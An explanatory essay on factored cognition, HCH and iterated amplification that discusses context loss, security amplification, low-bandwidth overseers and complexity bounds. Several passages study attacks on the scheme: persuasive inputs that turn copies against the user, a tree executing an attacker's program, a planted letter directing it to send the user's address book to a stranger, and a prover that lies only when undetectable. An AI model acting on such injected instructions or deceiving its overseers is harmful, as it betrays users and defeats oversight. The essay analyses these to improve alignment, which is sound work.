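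If copies always respond to the same text in the same way, five teams with identical instructions will return identical answers. To get different answers, the top node has to give the teams different instructions or use different people, as the defender's hand-picked group would allow. Disagreement between the teams can then reveal that the question has two readings, even if each team noticed only one. If they all agree, the wording may be clear, or they may all have misread it in the same way.

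Every parent in the tree writes its questions in ordinary language, so the critic's point about English applies at every level, but it is more serious at the root. A child that doubts a question about walking distance can, in principle, learn what its parent was trying to find out, because the parent's workspace contains notes. The user may not have written down what they meant by the root question, and may not have fully worked it out.

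The defender conceded that all this is harder for iterated amplification than for HCH. In HCH, most of the approaches the defender would try first begin by setting up the community that will eventually study the question, and iterated amplification can't support such elaborate structures. The defender thought extra caution would increase the human time needed for training by only a constant factor, regardless of the size of the tree the model represents. But the way training starts makes the checks harder to introduce. In the 2018 scheme, the model answers at random at first, so H gains nothing by asking it whether a question is ambiguous. H can also ask only a fixed number of subquestions, so if H has ten and uses three to look for misunderstandings, only seven remain for the task.

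### Knowledge that has to overlap

People in ordinary teams often catch a bad question because they know about more than their own part of the work. An engineer who had served on many design teams used this to argue against splitting work into small, separate pieces. The engineer agreed that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could alone, but only if they keep explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the same material. They need this shared understanding because the boundaries between the parts are "leaky", meaning that details of one part turn out to matter in another. The engineer expected a project to collapse if 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the original ten, because nobody would understand their own task well enough to do it.

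In one job, the engineer worked on a project's algorithms, checked the specifications of its lasers and programmable chips, and helped work out what its users needed. The engineer didn't claim to be the best person for each of these tasks, or even very good at them. But sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was a different algorithm, and sometimes a chip problem went away when someone realised that the team had slightly misunderstood the users' requirements. A node that received only the question "How can we make this laser more stable?" could answer it very well without finding out that a software change would make the extra stability unnecessary.

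A related objection rests on a comparison between thinking and a meeting. In a meeting, someone may sit silently until a colleague proposes an idea that they tried last week without success, and then speak up at once. In factored cognition, that person presents a report and leaves before the colleague makes the proposal. Nobody asks them about the idea, because nobody knows that they tried it. If the two people planning the fête had been in one room, the first mention of the hall would have prompted this kind of interruption.

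Giving everyone such an overview takes time that the nodes don't have. Suppose each person needs one minute to read what each of the others has found. With ten people, this takes nine minutes each, which fits into a node's 15 minutes. With 100 people it takes 99 minutes, and in the tree of 10,101 people it takes about a week without sleep. Summaries can shorten the reading, but whoever writes them has to guess which details will matter to people whose work they haven't seen.

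The engineer's account is one person's experience in a field where the parts of a product interact strongly, so it is weak evidence about tasks such as multiplication, whose parts don't. Copies of one person also start with an advantage over the engineer's colleagues, because they share a vocabulary and all their general knowledge. They would need to tell each other only what they had learned since the question was split, but that was what the second planner in the village hall example needed to know.

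## What happens when each copy may read only a few words?

Letting copies read more would help them catch bad questions, but Christiano worried that a message long enough to explain a whole project could also contain an argument that turns its reader against the project. In October 2016 he came up with a version of amplification in which each copy may read only very short inputs. This protects the copies from persuasion but takes away much of the context they had left.

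### Arguments that corrupt every copy

A majority vote can't correct a mistake that every copy makes. It also can't protect against an argument that persuades the person being copied to sabotage the work, because every copy who reads the argument will be persuaded too.

Christiano calls such an input an attack, meaning a series of messages after which a copy stops cooperating. It could be a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, and could arrive in the user's question or in a document. A copy might also think of one by chance and pass it on to others, and a larger tree has more copies who might do so.

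Christiano uses the term "security amplification" for combining copies into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. He assumes that any attack on a person must have at least a certain complexity. If the group breaks every question into pieces simpler than that, no copy reads an attack. A group made of such groups should be even harder to attack.

To make this precise, he imagines someone inventing questions at random and measures the complexity of a question Q by how unlikely it is to come up:

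k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Here µ(Q) is the probability of getting Q. Half the time, the person first thinks of some other question, splits it into N subquestions and picks one of those. A subquestion Q′ that could come from several parents Q₁, Q₂ and so on therefore has

µ(Q′) > (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

For example, the subquestion "When did this happen?" can come up when someone asks whether an event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If no parent question accounts for more than 1/(2N) of the parents' total probability, the subquestion is more likely than any of them, and so less complex. With N = 16 that share is 1/32, so the subquestion has to drop about five bits of information about its parent.

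Christiano was sure this wasn't the right definition, and a subquestion can be simpler than its parent for other reasons too. Still, the argument relies partly on the child being unable to guess what its parent was asking. The same kind of ignorance that limited a node to a 70% success rate in the headache example is part of what makes the node safe here.

### How small is small enough?

Christiano estimated how many inputs people could check. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. He suspected they would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often if they looked for weak spots instead of writing at random. He concluded that developers could test whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contain an attack. He would be surprised if they found one that worked on a careful, well-briefed person. He felt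 "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and didn't know where in between the attacks would start.

William Saunders (the William in the earlier discussion about ambiguity) used these numbers to distinguish two kinds of overseer. An overseer is the person who does the work at each node. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and may read as much as that time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only inputs from a small fixed set, including both its question and the replies from its children. It can pass on other material through pointers but can't look at it.

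Saunders worked out roughly what fits into sets of the two sizes:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs (thought probably safe) | 10³⁰ possible inputs (thought probably unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | about 27 bits | about 100 bits |
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
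| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

More words fit when the text is typical, because each word is partly predictable from the ones before it. Even so, "How many of these tablets should someone take for a headache?" has eleven words, which is slightly too long for the smaller set. Adding "who is six years old" brings it to sixteen. The parent could put the patient's age behind a pointer, but a node that opened the pointer might see the age without seeing what it was for.

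Saunders had mostly pictured the high-bandwidth version, but came to believe that Christiano's hopes rested on the low-bandwidth one. Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018) was a contest for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Saunders won $2,000 in it for explaining a constraint that would make people less optimistic about the approach. The confusion predated the contest, since as late as March 2016 Wei Dai had described a copy to Christiano as a simulated person with a day to think, and Christiano hadn't objected. Wei Dai later wished for a post warning everyone in big letters to throw out their old intuitions.

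### A node as a table of answers

If a node can receive only 10⁸ different inputs, developers can show each one to a person in advance and record the response. At 200,000 inputs per person per year, this takes 500 person-years, which is laborious but possible for a large organisation. The tree can then look up each response in the table without needing a person. If a person's response to the same input varies from day to day, the table can store several responses to it. Recording responses to 10³⁰ inputs at the same rate would take 5 × 10²⁴ person-years.

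The table makes checking much easier, because reviewers can look for bad entries before anyone uses the system. People can also spend as long as they need on each entry. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Saunders suggested that researchers write an "overseer's manual" that includes a checklist for behaving corrigibly and thorough analysis of how small questions might mislead. They could also spend a long time trying to trick the people who fill in the table.

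A lookup table's output depends only on its input. Saunders argued that anyone who doubts that a tree of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that a tree of low-bandwidth overseers could do it. Even if every node has a sensible person, each can judge only what they see. For example, a sensible person planning how to make toast would not disconnect the smoke alarm, but this relies on their seeing the toast, the alarm and the plan together. If no input contains all three, no entry in the table can reflect that person's good sense about them.

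Saunders therefore thought it misleading to describe the low-bandwidth scheme as an AI system learning from humans how to reason, because people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason and the system would then learn the result. With high-bandwidth overseers, developers can leave some hard problems until they arise, for instance by giving a wise person a summary of a difficult decision. If the overseers are low-bandwidth, developers have to know beforehand how to split such a decision into tiny pieces without producing something like the bad question about the user's values. The problem of universality is whether a table can support arbitrarily sophisticated thought if the tree uses it often enough.

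### Skills that work only on the whole

Wei Dai's main objection was that people can't write down much of what they know. A fluent translator has learned from many sentences and their translations, but can use the resulting skill only by translating. Dai describes the details as stored in the connections of a neural network, where they can be reached only by giving the network the kind of input it learned from. For a translator, that input is whole sentences in context.

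A translator who reads "L'avocat est trop mûr" writes "The avocado is too ripe" without noticing the ambiguity. A node that sees only "avocat" has to report that it can mean a lawyer or an avocado, and a node that sees only "mûr" reports "ripe" or "mature". Another node can choose the right pair if it has a rule that fruit ripens. People can write that rule down, but a translator who senses that a phrase is slightly sarcastic may not be able to state a rule for it.

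Wei Dai asked Christiano to show how a tree would find the meaning of a sentence, and chose a subtly ambiguous one about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds. In Christiano's sketch, a node tries every way of cutting the sentence in two. For each cut, it asks for the likely meanings of each part, then asks what each pair of meanings could mean together and how plausible that is. Its child nodes do the same with their parts. Pointers stand in for the phrases and their meanings, so no node has to read the whole sentence.

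The sentence has 20 words, so there are 19 places for the first cut and nearly 1.8 billion ways to cut it down to single words. Reusing saved answers would greatly reduce the work, because the sentence contains only 210 different runs of consecutive words. The literal reading is that some of the undisciplined children were this restless, and a looser reading is that undisciplined children in the class tended to be. Christiano wasn't sure that a tree could find the looser reading without a very large database search, or an explicit search through nearby meanings that someone might have confused with the literal one.

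Splitting also makes mistakes harder to repair. Someone fixing ordinary translation software can trace a fault by using their own feel for the language to judge whether intermediate results are sensible. Wei Dai pointed out that nobody inside the tree has this feel. Saunders proposed starting from the corrected final answer and asking at each node which replies would have to change to produce it, much as neural networks learn by passing errors backwards. Christiano didn't expect to use such a mechanism, and would instead add the failure to a store of experience and rely on whatever part of the system makes decisions from that store.

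According to Wei Dai, being corrigible is a skill much like translation. He noticed that when he tries to be corrigible, he forms a picture of the user from what he knows about them and about people in general. He uses it to interpret the request, then looks for an action that balances the request against the user's values while keeping the user in control. He could not fully explain how he does this. In HCH, a person applies this skill while breaking a request into smaller tasks. If the tree also splits up the work of choosing those tasks, no node may see enough of the request to apply the skill.

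This is an argument by analogy, so it doesn't prove that corrigibility disappears. Some corrigibility may survive as simple rules, such as "don't stop the user from switching you off". But as Wei Dai's description shows, these rules would have to replace a lot of knowledge.

### What Christiano was willing to lose

Christiano knew about the translation problem and proposed to keep splitting tasks anyway. No node would read a whole sentence, and the translations would get worse. After enough rounds, the system might have no knowledge of French and could recommend only something like consulting a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", which stands in for the original person but can answer only the billion most common questions.

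Christiano hoped the system could recover the lost skills from outside sources. A system that knows no French can still learn when to use a dictionary, how to learn from existing translations and when to ask a human translator, and it can store what it learns. This doesn't remove the danger of attacks, but he thought it might separate that danger from the problem of training the system.

Wei Dai objected that if the lowest nodes contribute little beyond carrying out literal instructions, it isn't clear why anyone should use amplification to learn from these outside sources when ordinary machine learning could do so directly. Dai also argued that the original dilemma returns whenever the source is a person. If the system shows a human translator long passages, one of them may contain an attack, and the system would then learn from a corrupted translator. If it shows only fragments, it can't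 learn the intended skill.

In his other reply, Christiano treated misunderstandings, like the bank robbery, as failures of competence. In his larger plan, the system should first reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour. Researchers should then find out whether this creates a "basin of attraction", a range of starting points from which the user's corrections lead to good outcomes. Finally, the system has to be competent enough to start inside that range. Christiano thought Wei Dai's concerns probably mattered most for this last step.

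Wei Dai realised during the discussion that he had taken "corrigible" to include understanding the user about as well as a person would. He still thought a system without this ability would either have to refuse most requests or make many more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano didn't think such a system would necessarily be more dangerous, because understanding the user is only one part of what makes an assistant safe. He also expected a system at human level to understand people about as well as its trained model allowed, regardless of how amplification had started. He called Wei Dai's post "a reasonable but not decisive objection".

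The reply about competence works better against failures that can still be corrected. If a system misreads a request for cheap flights and proposes a nine-hour stopover, the user can object, but if it has already bought non-refundable tickets, its willingness to accept correction no longer helps. Relying on correction therefore requires a node to know at least enough about the situation to recognise which actions can't be undone.

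The lost skills also affect whether the system could compete with less careful ones. In *Prize for probable problems*, Wei Dai argued that iterated amplification could not be both aligned and as capable as the best AI systems. At best, it could be aligned if it split tasks finely enough, or match those systems if it didn't. Christiano answered that he was trying to match particular learning algorithms. He saw knowledge that people can't safely hand over as a separate problem, which would exist with or without AI. This clarifies the goal, but a developer whose system learns from translators reading whole sentences may still get better translations.

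Wei Dai also pointed out that the intermediate tasks a tree uses to reproduce an ability may be harder to learn than the ability itself. In 2018, machine learning could produce a good translator from pairs of sentences, but as far as he knew it could not learn enough linguistics to translate equally well using explicit rules. Christiano agreed that this is a general limitation of amplification, because the model must be able to learn every intermediate task.

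### From a cat to a pixel

Christiano had some evidence that small pieces can replace a skill that people can't explain. Inspired by Geoffrey Irving's work on debate, he played three rounds of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge about what a picture shows. One debater says, "It's a cat because it has pointy ears." If the other disagrees, the first makes a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at.

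Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily. The game breaks a claim about a whole picture into a tree of smaller claims. Amplification could follow the tree in the other direction, from pixels to edges to ears to a cat. He took this as a strong sign that amplification could classify images, even though no node would see a whole image.

Wei Dai thought that this worked only for categories that the judge can explicitly tell apart. Photographs of two people who look alike are harder, because someone who knows them both can reliably say who is who but may be unable to say how they differ. As in the translation problem, if the debater can't name a difference, such as the shape of a nose or the distance between the eyes, there is no simpler claim for the next step.

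The debaters also have the advantage of seeing the whole picture, so they know which pixel would settle the argument. The copies in the tree have to piece together the ears without knowing that they are looking for a cat.

OpenAI tried a simplified version with a machine learning model as the judge. Two debaters who saw a whole image of a handwritten digit took turns choosing pixels to reveal, and the judge guessed the digit from those few pixels. The judge was a classifier that could already work from scattered pixels, so the experiment can test whether well-chosen fragments help a judge who has the relevant skill, but not whether nodes without that skill could build it from fragments.

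### Safe nodes in an unsafe tree

A tree might be unsafe even if every node in it is safe. Eric Langlois won $3,000 in Christiano's contest for arguing this. A tree that is useful for general questions can probably run any program, as many systems can even though their designers never intended it. If so, some inputs may make the tree run an attacker's program, even though no single node reads anything that could corrupt it. Langlois compared this to a known way of hacking software, in which the attacker makes a program run pieces of its own code in a harmful order, without adding any new code.

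Saunders added that narrow nodes may make such an attack harder to notice. Suppose a user asks the tree to deal with their post, and one letter contains an instruction to send the user's address book to a stranger. One node identifies the instruction, another finds the address book, and another works out how to send it. A person who read the whole letter would probably question why a stranger was giving instructions.

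These arguments don't show that every narrow tree is insecure. Harmful inputs might be too rare for attackers to find, which Saunders mentioned as something developers might have to hope for. But checking all 10⁸ entries in the table wouldn't show whether a tree is secure, because the attack would lie in how the tree combines them.

Saunders summed up the trade-off in the discussion below *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* Nodes allowed to read a lot could be generally competent but might end up working against the user, while nodes allowed to read only a little could avoid that but might not be competent enough to produce good results. He was unsure whether any amount in between would make nodes both safe enough and competent enough. He had some hope, because he thought it somewhat likely that a system needs more competence to cause harm on purpose than to understand what it knows about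 corrigibility.

Another participant proposed a direct test in which a malicious expert would advise an agent in a simulated world, sometimes recommending deceptive actions or attempts to seize influence. A tree of nodes without any context would have to catch every such recommendation. Someone replied that the test would be interesting but that there were no plans to run it. Trials with high-bandwidth overseers can settle only part of the question. If overseers who read whole questions can't split a task successfully, people limited to ten words won't either, but if those overseers succeed, someone still has to split each of their steps into much smaller ones.

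The 2018 discussion did not produce a set of inputs small enough to check but rich enough to keep a tree both competent and corrigible. Wei Dai was still sceptical in 2025. In the comments on his list *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, which includes corrigibility and iterated amplification, a reader asked whether anyone had made progress on the problems. Wei Dai answered that Christiano had acknowledged some of the ones he raised about amplification and had attempted solutions, "which I'm not convinced really work." He gave no new argument or test there, so the comment isn't evidence that such a set of inputs is impossible.

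## What can a tree of limited copies compute?

With recursion and pointers, a tree can run any program, even if no node sees more than a few words. For example, it can sort the list of a million numbers that is too long to fit into a question.

The top node receives "Sort #1" and opens #1, which contains a pointer to each half of the list. It sends each half to a child, gets back pointers to two sorted lists, and asks a third child to merge them. The merging node compares the first number in each list, puts the smaller one first, and asks a child of its own to merge the rest. If the nodes below keep halving their lists the same way, the tree needs at most about 19 million comparisons, and no node looks at more than two numbers.

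### One step of a machine per node

Ought extends this to every program by having the nodes act as a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a table of rules. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine what it writes, which way the head moves and which state comes next. If each node carries out one step, it needs to see only one cell. Ought would store the tape as a doubly linked list, in which every cell has pointers to both neighbours, so that the head can move either way.

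For example, a machine can add one to a binary number. It starts at the right-hand end in a state called "carry". If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads 0 or finds an empty cell, it writes 1 and stops. Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven. Each node receives the state, the symbol under the head, and pointers to the cells on either side:

| Node | Message it receives | What it does | Whole tape afterwards |
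|---|---|---|---|
| First | carry, 1, left #1, right #2 | writes 0, moves left | 1010 |
| Second | carry, 1, left #3, right #4 | writes 0, moves left | 1000 |
| Third | carry, 0, left #5, right #6 | writes 1, stops | 1100 |

To move left, the first node opens #1 and finds "1, then #3", the next symbol and a pointer to the remaining cells. It puts the 0 it has just written at the front of the cells on the right, which #4 now points to. The final tape holds 1100, which is twelve in binary. No node sees the last column of the table, and the messages would be just as short for a number with a million digits. None of the three people needs to know that they are adding or what the number counts.

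Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program written on their tape. The people in the tree therefore need only one fixed table of rules, whatever the task. Ought also suggests getting the same result by having the tree run a well-known textbook interpreter for the programming language Scheme.

### How hard a problem can the tree solve?

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the length of the input. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applies this idea to a scheme in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. It models the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means that it takes at most some fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³, on an input of length n. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If it only has to check a proposed solution, it can handle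 the class NP, which includes P. If it judges perfect debaters who make polynomially many statements, it can solve anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take.

They expected amplification to have similar power, because PSPACE also describes recursion to a polynomial depth. For example, a node counting the primes below 1,000 can ask one child about the numbers below 500 and another about the rest. If the children keep halving their ranges, after ten levels each node has a single number to test. Counting the primes among numbers of up to 100 binary digits takes only about 100 levels, but the tree has more than 10³⁰ nodes at the bottom.

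Irving and colleagues described these arguments as "analogies only". They also considered a judge who can follow only three statements at a time in a debate of 100. In theory this judge loses no power, but they thought real people might make more mistakes this way. An amateur can check that every move in a game of Go is legal and count the final score, but few arguments between people have such clear rules.

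Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, extended the analysis to HCH. He made three assumptions:

- The person H can solve any problem in P, but nothing harder.
- Training can produce a model M of any strength.
- H can consult M during training, and M's work doesn't count towards H's time.

A scheme "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, H has some strategy for which an optimal M always gives the right answer. H doesn't need to be able to verify the answer. The results are lower bounds, so a scheme might be able to do more.

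Hubinger first proved that weak HCH accesses PSPACE, using a strategy in which each question contains the machine's entire tape. H has time to copy the tape because its length is polynomial. About a week later, Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), raised the bound to EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. A machine that runs for that long can fill far more tape than H could copy, so the new strategy never passes the tape on.

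A commenter on the earlier post had sketched a short version of the proof, in which each question asks about one cell at one moment. The adding machine can illustrate it. Number its four cells from left to right, and suppose a node receives the question "What is in cell 3 after two steps?" It asks its children:

1. What was in cell 3 after one step? (A 1.)
2. Was the head on cell 3 after one step, and if so, in which state? (Yes, in "carry".)

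Under the rules, a machine in the "carry" state replaces a 1 with a 0, so the node replies "0". If the head had been elsewhere, the node would have replied "1", because a cell changes only when the head is on it. The children answer their own questions by asking about the start, and the original problem includes the tape's contents at that point.

Each question depends on a few questions about the previous step, so the tree always reaches the beginning of the computation. The questions also stay short. A machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps can use about 10³⁰ cells, but the number identifying any cell or step has at most 31 digits. The top node only has to ask whether the machine has accepted or rejected its input by the last step, but the tree is 2¹⁰⁰ levels deep.

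With pointers, H no longer needs the tape or the step number to be of polynomial length. Strong HCH therefore accesses R, the class of all yes-or-no problems that some algorithm is guaranteed to answer eventually. Hubinger's results, together with the earlier one for debate, are:

| Scheme | Class | What limits an algorithm for problems in this class |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating H directly | P | polynomial time |
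| Debate | PSPACE | polynomial memory |
| Weak HCH | EXP | exponential time |
| Strong HCH | R | it must eventually stop |

### What a "polynomial-time human" leaves out

According to the table, weak HCH should be able to sort a million numbers because sorting is in P, but Ought says that a tree without pointers can't. The claims are compatible because Hubinger's H gets more time for longer questions, while Ought's worker always gets 15 minutes.

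Some readers of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* objected to treating a person as a polynomial-time algorithm. One wrote that he could solve any logic puzzle of a certain kind with fewer than ten clauses, although the general problem is NP-complete (as hard as any problem in NP). But he couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. "Complexity classes impose scaling limits; humans have resource limits", he wrote. Hubinger replied that he had made the assumptions he needed for the proofs, and that they could reasonably be read as something like analogies that show how powerful the schemes are in theory.

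Another reader thought the results were bad news for safety. An optimal model would have to solve all of PSPACE efficiently, which no machine can do if PSPACE is larger than P, as most computer scientists believe. In that case no real model can be optimal. Existing arguments that these schemes are safe are about optimal models, so they may not apply to any model that anyone could train. A participant who accepted most of this answered that researchers would need guarantees that also hold for imperfect models.

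The same distinction between a fixed reasoner and one that grows with its task has since come up in research on language models. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that many proofs that language models can compute anything describe a family of models, with bigger models for longer inputs. A real model has a fixed context window, the stretch of text it can read at once, so what it can compute depends on how the surrounding software fills that window. If the software keeps replacing old text with a short summary, the system can store only a fixed amount of information. Other methods give it much more memory, and some make it as powerful as a Turing machine.

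Cui and colleagues also note that if the software can run arbitrary programs, the whole system is universal whatever the model does. Similarly, in Ought's construction, the pointers supply unlimited memory and the person only has to look up rules in a table. Anyone who can follow the table, careful or careless, would produce the same universal computer, so universality is not evidence that a tree makes good use of anyone's judgement.

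Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, studied a system that closely resembles weak HCH. A language model can call a fresh copy of itself, which sees only the question it receives and returns only an answer. If each copy can read S symbols, where S is at least the length of the input, the tree can solve any problem that takes time exponential in S. They also proved that no system of isolated calls with the same limit can do fundamentally better, unless it uses tools that are themselves more powerful. With a constant number of levels, however, the tree can do no more than a single model that keeps summarising its own work, and reaching full power may take exponentially many levels.

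In these proofs, every copy can read the whole original problem. In Yang and colleagues' proof, each context holds the input and a note of the current step and tape position. Hubinger's questions also begin with the original problem. The copies therefore have an important piece of global context, but they use it only to look up input symbols as they follow the rules, not to judge whether their question is worth asking.

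Hiding the rest of the tree can even help when a model has to learn such rules. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models given everything written so far with models given only the current subproblem. The models with full context could learn shortcuts, such as copying an earlier value that happened to match the final answer in the training examples. Their accuracy collapsed on problems only modestly longer than those in training, while the models with isolated contexts stayed accurate on much longer ones. But the theoretical argument for isolation assumes that the correct answer to a subproblem depends only on its description. This is true of "What is in cell 3 after two steps?" but not of "How many of these tablets should someone take for a headache?"

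### A program that nobody understands

Universality shows that a suitable decomposition exists for any computable task, but not that a person could find it. A commenter on Hubinger's post gave the extreme example of ignoring the input and printing a proof of Fermat's last theorem. This task is in P because a program could contain the proof. A tree of people could run that program, but somebody would have to find the proof first. The tree could instead generate every possible text and have its nodes check whether each is a valid proof, but even with only letters and spaces, there are about 10¹⁴³ texts of 100 characters.

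Irving and colleagues see an advantage for debate here. In ordinary amplification, a person has to think of the subquestions, or a model has to learn them from a person's examples. In debate, a trained opponent looks for the weak point in an answer, which may help when no person could find good subquestions.

Even when the decomposition is known, a trained model may compute less than the tree could, because it makes mistakes in carrying out the steps. Yang, Srebro and Li trained a small language model to solve logic puzzles by guessing the value of one variable and giving the rest of the puzzle to a child copy. This procedure always finds the answer if every step is correct, and the software showed every copy the original puzzle. The model solved 98% of easy puzzles and 95% of medium ones, but only 64% of hard ones, where guessing would have scored 50%. It had never trained on hard puzzles,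 and the much larger models in the comparison solved at most 53% of them.

If the tree runs a program correctly, the good intentions of the people in it may have no influence on the result. Suppose the three people who turned 1011 into 1100 were increasing the number of tablets in a prescription from eleven to twelve, and twelve is a dangerous dose. Any of them would have objected if they had known, but each saw only "carry, 1" or "carry, 0", and the correct response to that is the same whether the number counts tablets or sheep. Adding more conscientious people wouldn't help, for the same reason that a table of recorded responses contains no objection to a plan that appears in none of its entries.

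A defender of HCH has suggested instructing the people not to run arbitrary programs. A critic replied that by this standard HCH is trivially safe, because its members could refuse to answer anything but simple arithmetic. Calling HCH safe therefore means little without saying how capable it has to be. The defender agreed, and said that HCH with real people and careful instructions seemed more likely to be too weak than unsafe. That may be right, but under those instructions the theorems can't support the claim that HCH is powerful, because their proofs rely on the behaviour the instructions forbid. Evidence about a tree of people who understand their work has to come from what people can do in a limited time.

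### From no calculus to general relativity

paulfchristiano's guess that a ten-level tree with pointers might get from no calculus to general relativity is an estimate of this kind. With one day per person, and ten times as many people on each level as on the one above, the work comes to

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 person-days,

or about three million person-years. Paulfchristiano said it was hard to know whether that would be enough.

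Three million person-years of labour seems generous. Physicists took about 250 years to get from the invention of calculus to general relativity. Spread over that period, the same labour would be 12,000 people working full time, which is probably far more than the number of physicists for most of those years. But many physicists spent decades learning and thinking about their subject, whereas nobody in the tree has more than a day.

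This is why cousin_it objected that a day is too short for calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like for people at different levels of the tree. Paulfchristiano didn't reply to this in the thread, but here is a sketch of an answer. Suppose that learning calculus takes 150 hours. At eight hours a day that is nearly 19 days, so no one in the tree ever learns it. The top node could use its first few questions to have a manual written, with more than 100 million person-days of work available for each question. It could then pass later children a pointer to the manual without reading the manual itself. Someone who needs the slope of x³ could look up the rule, which is to multiply by the power and then reduce the power by one, and reply "3x²" without knowing what a slope is for.

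Pointers are essential to this plan. Without them, a parent has to read whatever a child sends and retype the parts that other children need, so a manual can't be longer than a person can copy in a day.

It is harder to see who in the tree would have the main idea. In 1907, Einstein noticed that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight, and he needed another eight years and an unfamiliar kind of geometry to turn this into general relativity. In the tree, one person might write down the remark about falling while another writes a page on curved surfaces. Someone with only a day to spend on both would have to see that they belong together. A very thorough search through pairs of ideas might bring these two to the same person, but that person would still have to recognise that the pair was important.

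The universality results are of little help at this size. If the people only simulated a machine step by step, each of the billion at the bottom might manage 1,000 steps by hand in a day. That is a trillion steps in total, which an ordinary laptop can do in less than an hour. If the tree can discover general relativity, it must be because the people in it understand much of the information they handle.

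Optimists sometimes argue instead from what one person could do with an enormous amount of time. Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ makes the work take 100 times as long. After three 20-point drops, someone with an IQ of 120 would need 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion. This assumes that extra time can always make up for less ability. It also assumes a single person who remembers what they have learned, whereas a tree has to get the same result from people who all start afresh each morning.

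### More than one consistent set of answers

All these estimates assume that each question has a definite answer, but the definition of HCH requires only that its answers be consistent with one another. A consistent set of answers to all questions is called a fixed point, and there may be many or none. Suppose the person answers question A by repeating HCH's answer to question B, and answers B by repeating its answer to A. Then "yes" to both is consistent, and so is "no" to both. If the person instead answers a question by reversing HCH's answer to that same question, no answer is consistent.

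Besides the answer that brainwashes its reader, cousin_it suggested a subtler bad fixed point. HCH might be irrationally convinced that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. Each copy would believe this only because the copy it consulted did. Cousin_it also asked whether a practical approximation to HCH would reach the right fixed point.

The answer is unique if people ask only questions that are smaller than their own, by some measure that can't keep shrinking forever. People can then answer the smallest questions without asking anyone else, and those answers determine the answers to the next smallest, and so on up. The proof about exponential time works this way because each question refers to an earlier step. A budget of calls has the same effect if every child gets less than its parent had.

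Training can then find the right answers in the same order. In the adding machine example, a model that starts with random answers can first learn what was on the tape at the start, then after one step, and so on. The circular pair of questions has no such starting point. If the model begins with "yes" for A and "no" for B, a perfect round of training swaps the answers, and the next round swaps them back.

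This removes beliefs that rest only on each other, but it can't guarantee that the remaining answer is good. If a copy at the bottom of the tree misunderstands its question or writes a persuasive but bad argument, its answer still has a definite effect on the copies above it.

### Could the tree match Ramanujan?

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu (2019) asked about Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician whose best ideas seemed to arrive without any steps. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and mathematicians have since proved almost all of them correct. Christiano hoped that HCH could "epistemically dominate" other computations, meaning roughly that it would know anything they could be said to know. Zhu reasoned that if it could, it should be able to dominate an AI theorem-prover that thought like Ramanujan.

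In one well-known story, a friend read Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The task is to find n and a house x such that the house numbers to the left of x have the same sum as those to its right. A tree can check the answer n = 288 and x = 204 by having one child add the numbers from 1 to 203 and another add those from 205 to 288, since both get 20,706. It can also find the answer by trying all 451 possible values of n. Ramanujan gave a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then the answer came to him.

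Zhu thought that explicit reasoning in words could verify results like Ramanujan's. He saw no reason to think it could reproduce the intuitions behind them, and as far as he knew, no mathematician since had reasoned in Ramanujan's style. A reader of Zhu's post replied that Ramanujan's thinking probably wasn't wholly different from that of other brilliant mathematicians, so anything that could imitate today's Fields medallists could imitate him too. That would make Ramanujan less of a special case, but a tree of people who each have one day to work might not be able to imitate a Fields medallist either.

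Another reader guessed that HCH would have to work out why the theorem-prover's methods succeed and then reason in the same way. Christiano had assumed that HCH could dominate a computation with a budget only a constant factor larger. The reader doubted this, because understanding a convoluted algorithm might require new theory, and the work required could grow much faster than the algorithm's size. Someone else pointed out that for some purposes HCH could label any computation it can't understand within its budget as problematic. That is safer, but HCH would then reject a prover like Ramanujan just when its results were most useful.

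HCH might not need to reproduce an intuition to use it. If the prover has made 1,000 claims that people could check and all were true, a node can reasonably trust the next one, much as mathematicians took Ramanujan's unproved formulas seriously. This record is harder to rely on for claims that nobody can check, because a prover that tells the truth only when it could be caught lying would have the same record as one that always tells the truth. To tell them apart, a node would have to know something about how the prover works inside.

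## Does sending context down the tree solve the problem?

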